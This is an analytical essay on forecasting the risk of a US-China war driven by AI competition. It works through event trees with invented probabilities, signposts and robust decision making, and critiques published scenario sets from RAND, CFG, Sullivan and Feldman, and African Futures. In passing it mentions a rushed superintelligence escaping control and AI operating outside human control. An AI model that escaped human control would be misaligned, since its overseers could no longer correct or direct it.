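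Another rule is that, without an international agreement, one developer cannot be at least a year ahead of everyone else while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but both hold if a Chinese developer is a year ahead, so the rule removes that future as well. Ritchey recommends staying open to combinations that seem strange at first, and this example shows why someone outside the group should check the combinations it has discarded.

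The Centre for Future Generations also left out some plausible combinations because they seemed less useful to policymakers, so a future missing from its set is not necessarily unlikely. The researchers had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some of the outside experts who reviewed the scenarios thought it could settle into a long standoff, so the final set includes both endings. The researchers chose not to assign probabilities to the scenarios.

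### The event tree

An event tree starts from the present and divides at each uncertain event. Each branch has a conditional probability, which is the chance of that event if everything earlier on the same path has happened. Multiplying these probabilities along a path, as with the five premises, gives the chance of that path. Adding the chances of all the paths that end in war gives the chance of war.

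The tree below covers whether the United States and China go to war within ten years. All its numbers are invented. "Attack" means an attack large enough to start a war, so sabotage that both sides keep limited does not count.

| Path to war | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One country gains a lead that looks decisive, its rival notices in time, and the rival attacks | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.015 |
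| No such lead appears, a crisis over Taiwan begins, and the crisis becomes a war | 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.014 |
| **Total** | | **0.029** |

The total is 2.9 percent. The probabilities of the two paths can be added because one path begins with a lead and the other without one, so they cannot both happen.

The analyst can then change one estimate at a time to see which ones matter most.

| Estimate doubled | From | To | New total |
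|---|---|---|---|
| A lead that looks decisive appears | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.8 percent |
| The rival notices in time | 0.5 | 1.0 | 4.4 percent |
| The rival attacks | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.4 percent |
| A Taiwan crisis begins | 0.2 | 0.4 | 4.3 percent |
| The crisis becomes a war | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 percent |

Doubling the chance of a lead has the smallest effect, because it also makes the path without a lead less likely. If the chance of a lead is only 3 percent, the total chance of war is still about 2.1 percent, nearly all of it from Taiwan. With these numbers, people can disagree strongly about whether AI will produce a decisive lead and still agree fairly closely on the chance of war.

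### Paths that the tree omits

The tree has only two paths to war. The table below adds three of the others described in earlier sections, again with invented numbers. Each calculation includes only the futures in which none of the earlier paths has led to war, so no future is counted twice.

| Added path | Calculation | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| The leading country attacks to preserve its lead | 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.05 | 0.014 |
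| One country has a lead, neither attacks because of it, and a Taiwan crisis becomes a war | 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.005 |
| An accident or a smaller war draws in both countries | 0.951 × 0.01 | 0.010 |

The first 0.95 is the chance that the lagging country has not attacked, and the second is the chance that the leader has not. The new total is about 5.8 percent, twice the original. None of the added paths looks very likely by itself, so an analyst could leave them all out.

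Other missing paths, such as a government attacking because it wrongly believes its rival has a lead, would raise the total further. The tree also gives a Taiwan crisis the same chance of becoming a war whether or not one country is ahead in AI. If that chance were twice as high when one country is ahead, the second added path would contribute 0.011 to the total instead of 0.005.

A total of 2.9 percent also looks more exact than it is. Suppose the analyst admits that the five original estimates could lie anywhere in these ranges:

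- A lead that looks decisive: 10 to 60 percent
- The rival notices in time: 30 to 80 percent
- The rival attacks: 2 to 30 percent
- A Taiwan crisis: 10 to 40 percent
- The crisis becomes a war: 3 to 30 percent

The total could then range from about 0.3 to 19 percent, even before adding the missing paths. The extremes are unlikely, because nearly every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Still, reporting the whole range would be more honest than reporting 2.9 percent.

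### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event that shows which branch the world is entering. It works best if people choose it in advance, because in a crisis they may see what they expect. They should also decide who will watch for it and what to do if it appears.

| Branch | Possible signpost | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One country gains a lead that looks decisive | Independent testers find that its AI can do months of research without help and its rival's cannot | Either country may be hiding its best system |
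| No such lead appears | Each country matches the other's new capabilities within a few months | AI may be about to improve much faster |
| The rival notices | Its leaders start an emergency AI program or put its laboratories under military control | They may have other reasons, such as industrial policy |
| The rival prepares to attack | It disperses its nuclear forces, sends diplomats home and probes the power supplies of data centers | It may be afraid of being attacked |
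| A Taiwan crisis begins | China restricts shipping around the island or calls up reserves | A large exercise can look like preparation for war |
| The crisis becomes a war | Officials stop answering calls as the two forces begin to exchange fire | There may be little time left to respond |

One signpost should rarely change an estimate completely. Suppose the test result in the first row would appear 60 percent of the time if a lead was coming and 20 percent of the time if it was not. If the chance of a lead was 30 percent before the test, the result raises it to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or about 56 percent. In the original two-path tree, this raises the chance of war from 2.9 percent to about 3.7 percent. That increase would justify more diplomacy and better protection for data centers, but it would be a poor reason for an attack.

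### Robust decision making

Sometimes people disagree too much for any tree to be useful. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) uses the term "deep uncertainty" for cases in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different events are, or how good or bad the outcomes would be. War over AI can involve all three, since analysts disagree about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, how likely a decisive advantage is, and how much risk of war to accept to slow AI down.

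Robust decision making starts from the policies instead of a forecast. It looks for one that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures:

1. The participants list the uncertainties they cannot control, the actions they could take, the ways those actions might work out, and how they will judge the results.
2. A computer combines these into hundreds or even millions of futures and scores each policy in each of them.
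3. Analysts search for the futures in which a policy does badly and work out what those futures have in common.
4. They improve the policy or add a new one, and test again.

As RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes it, the cycle continues until the decision-makers settle on a robust strategy.

Lempert and colleagues compare policies by their regret. A policy's regret in a given future is the best score any policy could have achieved there minus the score this policy gets, so the best policy for that future has a regret of zero.

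The example below compares two American policies. "Race" means seeking the largest possible lead in AI. "Hedge" means protecting data centers, staying close to the frontier of AI and negotiating limits with China. The scores are invented and run from 0 (worst for the United States) to 100 (best).

| Future | Score: race | Score: hedge | Regret: race | Regret: hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An American lead proves decisive, and China does not attack | 80 | 50 | 0 | 30 |
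| AI improves gradually, and both countries keep up | 60 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| A Taiwan crisis begins when neither country has a decisive lead | 40 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| China sees an American lead coming and prepares to attack | 10 | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| **Largest regret** | | | **45** | **30** |

Hedging has the smaller maximum regret, so a government that wanted to avoid the worst mistake would hedge. But if the last three futures are equally likely, racing has the lower average regret when the first future has more than about a 45 percent chance. Lempert and colleagues recommend this kind of test, in which analysts ask how much the probabilities would have to differ to change the conclusion. Two officials who can't agree on the chance of a decisive and peaceful American victory might still agree that it is below 45 percent.

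Shell's planners used regret too. They were convinced that oil supplies would soon be disrupted, but they wrote two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. These let managers see how much they would regret preparing too early.

Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret can make the choice depend on one very unlikely future. Suppose someone adds a fifth future in which hedging has a regret of 60 and racing has none. Racing would then have the smaller maximum regret, even if the new future had only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Lempert and colleagues also point out that participants can manipulate the result by misstating their views. They prefer to look for a policy with small regret in many futures and state plainly where it would fail.

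A policy that can change is often more robust than a fixed one. The United States might hedge at first and race only if signposts showed a decisive lead was within reach and China was unlikely to attack. If this policy scored 65, 68, 58 and 50 in the four futures, its largest regret would be 15. The advantage depends on reading the signposts correctly, because switching to racing at the wrong moment could provoke the attack the policy was meant to avoid.

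The scores depend on values as well as facts. Someone who expects a rushed superintelligence to escape control would give racing much less than 80 in the first future, and a Chinese official would score the whole table differently. Lempert and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison with several ways of judging success. Their example was global economic growth and environmental damage over a century, and they could adapt an existing simulation for it. Nobody has a tested simulation of when governments start wars over AI, so experts would have to write the rules for the computer to use.

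If 200 of 1,000 simulated futures end in war, that does not mean war has a 20 percent chance. The analysts may have deliberately included many dangerous futures to find a policy's weak points. Lempert and colleagues think it is safer to include some impossible futures than to leave out a possible one that matters, because analysts can later remove an implausible future if the result depends on it.

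### Do scenarios improve judgment?

Shell is the most famous example of successful scenario planning. Its planners expected a sharp rise in oil prices around 1975, and the crisis came in the autumn of 1973. But Wack acknowledges that after the 1972 scenarios, no more than a third of the company's most important decision-making centers acted on what they had learned. He concluded that good scenarios were not enough unless they changed how managers thought the world worked. Wack also led the work he describes, and he does not compare Shell with similar companies that did not use scenarios.

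Controlled experiments provide better evidence, and some of it is discouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's notes on the book, experts in the main study usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, so their estimates had to total 100 percent. In other experiments, Tetlock had experts think through more detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. The more ways they imagined for an outcome to happen, the more likely they thought it was, and their probabilities often added up to more than 100 percent. The effect was strongest among the flexible thinkers who had made the better forecasts in the main study.

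Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found a similar effect when they asked experts about the Cuban missile crisis. Experts who first considered specific ways the crisis could have become more violent thought a violent outcome had been more likely.

An analyst who adds paths to a tree of wars over AI could easily make the same mistake. Suppose she starts with an 85 percent chance of peace and a 15 percent chance of war. She then thinks of three routes to war and gives them 10, 8 and 7 percent, but leaves peace at 85, so the total is 110 percent. Dividing every number by 1.1 brings the total back to 100, but the chance of war is still about 23 percent, well above her first estimate.

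But her first estimate may have been too low, because people also neglect possibilities that nobody has shown them. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers left out some major causes, people raised the probability of "all other problems" far too little. Even experienced mechanics made this mistake. A detailed tree can therefore lead people to overestimate the probability of the listed paths and underestimate that of the missing ones.

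Training seems to improve forecasting in general. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a course on common errors in judgment during a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. The course took less than an hour, and those who took it were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than those who did not. An earlier course in the tournaments taught forecasters to imagine new futures and use decision trees, but warned them not to overpredict change or let their probabilities add up to more than 100 percent. The tournament questions were about events that researchers could check fairly soon, so the results may not apply to a war that might start ten years from now.

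Analysts can reduce both kinds of error by estimating the overall chance of war before they divide it into paths. They should include a branch for causes that nobody has thought of, make the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 100 percent, and compare the combined chance of war across the branches with their first estimate. If it has doubled, they need to find out whether they discovered a real danger or only described a familiar one in more detail. A second group that builds its own tree without seeing the first can help them tell which.

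## What published sets of futures say about war

Four groups have published sets of futures that go beyond the two endings of *AI 2027* and the two outcomes in Anthropic's paper. Only a few of these futures include a war between great powers, and the groups disagree about whether a close contest between the United States and China is dangerous or reassuring.

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, wrote the Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) with Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government. It describes eight possible worlds, one for each combination of answers to three questions: whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier.

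*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) describes eight futures. Several developers race closely in four of them, and one developer leads in the other four. Each group of four contains a future in which AGI strengthens the United States, one in which it strengthens America's rivals, one in which it weakens both, and one in which development stops.

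*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five stories built by morphological analysis. Each has two endings, and the stories finish between 2028 and 2032.

African Futures and Innovation, a program of the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, looks much further ahead, to 2050, with four futures: Sustainable World, Divided World, Growth World and World@War. Its *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* reconsiders them in light of recent progress in AI.

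| Set | How the makers chose the branches | Does great-power war occur? | What causes it | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman, eight worlds | Three questions with two answers each | Not in any of the eight | Accidents and clashes between automated systems are a danger, especially in World One | Agreed restraint, communication, or a US lead large enough to let Washington slow down |
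| Pavel and colleagues, eight futures | One or several leading developers, combined with four outcomes; chosen for impact and revised after 26 interviews | In one, "Mushroom Cloud Computing" | China fears permanent decline because of America's AI lead and chip restrictions | Nuclear weapons and trade may restrain China |
| CFG, five stories with ten endings | Nine yes-or-no factors, followed by the team's judgment and expert review | In "Hot war," one ending of the arms race story | China fears American superhuman AI, and Washington refuses a pause | Concessions and outside inspectors, in the story's other ending |
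| African Futures and Innovation, four futures | Contrasting paths for the world, compared with a business-as-usual forecast | World@War has a series of wars, but the article does not name the countries that fight | Conflicts that begin in the Middle East or elsewhere | Parity in AI, if it leads the two powers to govern the technology together |

### When China moves first

In RAND's "Mushroom Cloud Computing," the American lead in AI grows while export controls deny China advanced chips. China's leaders fear economic strangulation and losing their hold on power. Pavel and colleagues compare the leaders' position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor. China might respond by trying harder to control Taiwan, including by threatening force. The report labels this future "War," although the scenario ends with only the danger of a conflict "that could spiral out of control."

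Besides Pearl Harbor, Pavel and colleagues cite the 2003 American invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet attack on Iran as evidence that states take military risks to stop a rival's technology. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and Stuxnet was covert sabotage that did not start a war. Both cases fit the pattern of past attacks on weaker states better than they fit a Chinese attack on the United States. Pavel and colleagues recognize that China's nuclear weapons and its place in the world economy could hold it back, but say this may not be enough if Chinese leaders believe AGI will decide the balance of power.

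The scenario also assumes that seizing or destroying a few key sites would cripple a rival's AI program. If that is wrong, China would gain much less from a war, and Pavel and colleagues think AGI would more likely spread to many countries.

Another of the report's futures, "The New '90s," begins from similar conditions and ends without war. American companies lead by more than a year, perhaps because export controls keep China short of computing power, and America's rivals become too weak to challenge it. The report does not explain when a growing American lead would stop provoking China and start deterring it. Its framework cannot answer that question because the outcome is one of the framework's two dimensions.

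CFG's arms race story gives a fuller account of how a war might start:

1. In 2026 the American president secretly brings three leading AI companies into a government project. China discovers it and forms its own national consortium.
2. In 2027 China steals the leading American models and catches up, then begins to fall behind again.
3. In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts much of the power to China's main AI site and costs the program a month. China attacks power grids near American data centers, but backup generators limit the damage.
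4. Forecasts suggest that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029. Chinese leaders worry that it could stop their nuclear missiles, or disable them before launch.
5. In July 2028 China's president proposes a joint pause on military AI and links it to Chinese action around Taiwan. Washington refuses because it could not verify the pause.

In "Hot war," Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later. Automated systems on both sides retaliate within seconds, and explosions destroy Taiwan's leading chip factories. As China starts to lose, it hits several American data centers with precision strikes. The United States strikes data centers in China and warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike.

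In the other ending, "Multipolar world," China blockades Taiwan. The United States gives China 72 hours to end the blockade, and China threatens to use nuclear weapons unless the United States halts its secret AI work. The American president then agrees to pause some military AI programs if China does the same. China also cuts tariffs and guarantees supplies of critical minerals, while the United States gives up further restrictions on AI hardware. Other countries send auditors to data centers and chip plants. Cyberattacks and accusations continue, but neither government is willing to escalate over evidence it cannot confirm.

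The two endings share the same history until July 2028, so the comparison is fairly clean. Unlike a landing, a blockade leaves time to bargain, as it did in the Cuban missile crisis. In July Washington rejects a pause that it cannot verify, but after a nuclear threat it accepts one that it still cannot verify. A pause in the story therefore depends on how much uncertainty American leaders will tolerate, as well as on inspection technology.

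In "Hot war", a country responds to a strike on its data centers with a nuclear warning, whereas supporters of MAIM hope that governments could keep such a strike limited. A fictional president's decision doesn't show what a real one would do, but the reaction is plausible if the country is using the data centers to help run the war.

### Tense futures without war

In RAND's "Cold War 2", the United States and China have roughly equal economies, armed forces and AGI. They compete over Taiwan, the South China Sea and foreign customers. Their drones, submarines and cyber weapons could clash by mistake, but the scenario does not describe a war.

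In another RAND future, "The Corked Bottle," an AI accident leads to a treaty that limits AGI and opens data centers to monitoring. Both powers sign it and then cheat. The treaty slows development, but inspections are patchy, so each country watches for sudden scientific or economic gains that might reveal the other's secret work.

CFG tells a similar story in "Unstable pause." Washington and Beijing agree not to release more capable models but let companies keep building them in private. Military work continues, and some American officials come to think AI could decide a war over Taiwan within two years. In 2031 both governments begin limited research programs with their best systems, and their generals treat these programs as a race. An agreement that restricts only the release of models would do little about the capabilities rivals fear most.

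War seems least likely in CFG's "Plateau," where AI progress stalls. By late 2026 policymakers no longer expect AI systems to give anyone a decisive military advantage, and talk of an arms race fades, though the two countries remain in a trade war. RAND has no comparable future because Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and transformative, but half of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds have no superintelligence.

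### Chip controls in different worlds

Suppose the United States tightened its chip controls again. The effects would depend on which of the eight worlds it was in.

| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy** | World One | World Two |
| **Superintelligence, easy to copy** | World Three | World Four |
| **Progress levels off, hard to copy** | World Five | World Six |
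| **Progress levels off, easy to copy** | World Seven | World Eight |

In World One, a lead could last, so each month of delay for China would be valuable. Sullivan and Feldman would therefore tighten controls as far as the government could enforce them, at every stage of chip production and with allies' help.

This is also the world in which controls are most likely to provoke an attack. If superintelligence is near and China cannot catch up once it falls behind, a chip embargo threatens China's future independence, which is the reasoning behind RAND's war scenario. Sullivan and Feldman recommend protecting data centers against sabotage in World One, but they do not discuss whether the controls could lead China to fight.

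In World Three, the value of chip controls depends on why copying is easy. If China can make its own advanced chips, the controls are nearly useless. If it catches up by stealing models or training on their answers, it still needs chips to run what it copies, so the controls can buy time. China would have less reason to go to war over the controls, because it would expect to close the gap anyway.

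In **World Five**, controls still slow China down, but the United States also wants other countries to adopt American systems, and strict rules could get in the way. Falling behind would cost China money and some military strength, but it would probably not put China at America's mercy, so an attack would be hard to justify.

In World Seven, China quickly copies whatever the controls are meant to protect. Sullivan and Feldman think controls would bring less benefit here and might, in extreme cases, help China win customers abroad. The controls would have little effect on the military balance, though they could still spoil talks on other subjects.

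Controls can also help determine which world the United States is in, because they make American breakthroughs harder to copy. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of superintelligence and a 40 percent chance that it would be hard to copy, and that China would race in 80 percent of the futures with superintelligence. World One then has a probability of 9.6 percent (0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8), and World Three, where copying is easy, has 14.4 percent (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8). If tighter controls raise the chance that copying is hard to 60 percent, World One rises to 14.4 percent and World Three falls to 9.6 percent.

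If war has a 15 percent chance in World One and a 5 percent chance in World Three, the shift raises their combined contribution to the risk of war from about 2.2 to 2.6 percent. The increase is small, and it would be a decrease if World Three were more dangerous than World One. But an official who asked only whether controls help the United States in World One would miss the effect.

Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to test each policy against the world they think most likely, then against the worst ones. They also ask which policies Washington could reverse. Washington could quickly withdraw a licensing rule, but the chip industry that China had built in response would remain.

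### Could rivalry make the world safer?

The African Futures and Innovation program argues that near equality in AI between the United States and China is good news. Nuclear weapons have been used in war only when a single country had them. Once the Soviet Union reached parity, the program argues, fear of mutual destruction prevented their use, even in the Cuban missile crisis. The two powers then built a system to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The program argues that AI needs a similar system, and that the United States and China are unlikely to accept one unless they are roughly equal. It puts the current gap at seven months, or 2.7 percent in model performance, and considers that essentially parity.

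The nuclear history does not fit this account very well. The United States had a large advantage in nuclear weapons in 1962, so the Cuban crisis ended peacefully without parity. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the program gives as an example of the resulting oversight, was founded in 1957, five years before the crisis. Washington held back because even a few Soviet bombs might have reached American cities. Two countries with equally good AI models cannot necessarily threaten each other with that kind of damage. If they are safe from attack, it is mainly because they still have nuclear weapons.

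Equality could still reduce the danger, because a small gap gives neither side much reason to attack preventively. It could also make an agreement to slow down easier for Beijing to accept.

CFG assumes the opposite. Its researchers chose a narrow American lead as one of the conditions for their arms race story because they thought it would make the competition "highly volatile." RAND's "Cold War 2" likewise treats parity as a reason for both countries to keep racing and avoid cooperating on safety.

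These views are compatible if a small gap is harmless when AI improves slowly but dangerous when it improves very quickly. Published models are at parity, but the United States leads in chips, cloud computing and private investment, as African Futures and Innovation itself notes. Any of these leads could widen the gap later.

The program's other main proposal is to end powerful open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody could switch them off if terrorists obtained them. But open models are one way countries catch up, so a ban might keep dangerous systems from terrorists but also make the leading powers less equal.

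None of this argument comes from the program's forecasts to 2050. In those forecasts, China's economy that year is 22 percent larger than America's at market exchange rates under business as usual, and 60 percent larger with the wars in World@War.

A war that wrecked Chinese ports and factories would be unlikely to increase China's advantage, so the 60 percent figure makes sense only if the wars do more economic damage to the United States, or if China stays out of the worst of them. The program also assumes that America's alliances do not survive the Trump administration. It expects AI systems to do much of the fighting eventually, with unpredictable results, and acknowledges that the scenario does not adequately account for AI outside human control. That uncertainty is too large to support such an exact figure. The forecast also assumes that the wars happen, so it does not estimate their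 probability.

### Why counting the wars gives no probability

The four sets contain 30 futures if each of CFG's endings counts separately. Three have war as their subject: "Mushroom Cloud Computing," "Hot war" and World@War. They make up 10 percent of the futures, but that share doesn't measure the chance of war.

That would be a mistake even if all 30 futures were well researched, because they are not equally likely. Pavel and colleagues deliberately included unlikely events with severe consequences, and CFG did not assign probabilities to its stories.

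The count also depends on how the writers divide their stories. If CFG had split "Hot war" into nuclear and non-nuclear endings, the share of its endings with a war would have risen from 1 in 10 to 2 in 11, without any change in how dangerous the world is.

The absence of war from Sullivan and Feldman's worlds is no more informative, because each world describes conditions under which a war could begin. An analyst could estimate the probability of war by treating the worlds as branches of an event tree, as in this table of invented numbers.

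| Worlds | Chance of being there | Chance of war if there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 percent | 15 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Two to Four | 20 percent | 5 percent | 1.0 percent |
| Five to Eight | 70 percent | 2 percent | 1.4 percent |
| **Total** | | | **3.9 percent** |

Agreement between the sets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may come partly from the groups reading and advising one another. CFG's outside reviewers included two people who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that Pavel and colleagues cite. RAND's Jeff Alstott reviewed CFG's work, and the RAND report acknowledges his support.

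RAND's interviews add little on this point. Most of the interviewees were AI experts, and none of the futures RAND first showed them was a war between great powers, so the interviews don't establish how likely they considered one.

### What the sets leave out

None of the sets has a branch for whether nuclear deterrence survives. CFG's original 25 factors included AI that could undermine deterrence through missile defense or hacking, but the team dropped that factor because it thought superintelligence would probably make this possible. As a result, no scenario is devoted to Fearon's view, in which superintelligence arrives and a threatened country can still retaliate. Yet in that future, a government could lose the AI race badly and still have little reason to start a war.

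The sets also do not separate what AI can do from what leaders think it can do. Pavel and colleagues say that perceptions could drive a conflict, but none of their futures has China going to war over an American breakthrough that did not actually happen. In Sullivan and Feldman's framework, a government would make the same mistake if it were in World Eight but believed it was in World One.

China starts the war in every story that says which country does. No set describes an American attack to preserve a monopoly, although Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to attack for that reason than to prevent a rival's monopoly. Sullivan and Feldman come close. They write that if the United States reached superintelligence first in World One, it would have to decide "whether to take steps to prevent others from reaching the same capability," and they raise the same possibility in World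 Four. They do not specify the steps, which could range from better security at American laboratories to bombing Chinese ones.

The published sets also leave out a war over Taiwan fought for reasons unrelated to AI. CFG removed a Taiwan crisis from its list of main factors because it saw such a crisis mainly as an influence on chip supplies and the AI race. In both CFG's and RAND's stories, China acts because of AI.

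The accounts also end too early to show whether fighting would achieve anything. CFG stops "Hot war" at the nuclear warning. RAND classifies its war under futures in which AGI development halts, but it does not explain how a war would end research in both countries and everywhere else. None of the accounts includes an estimate of how much time an attack would be likely to gain, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to attack.
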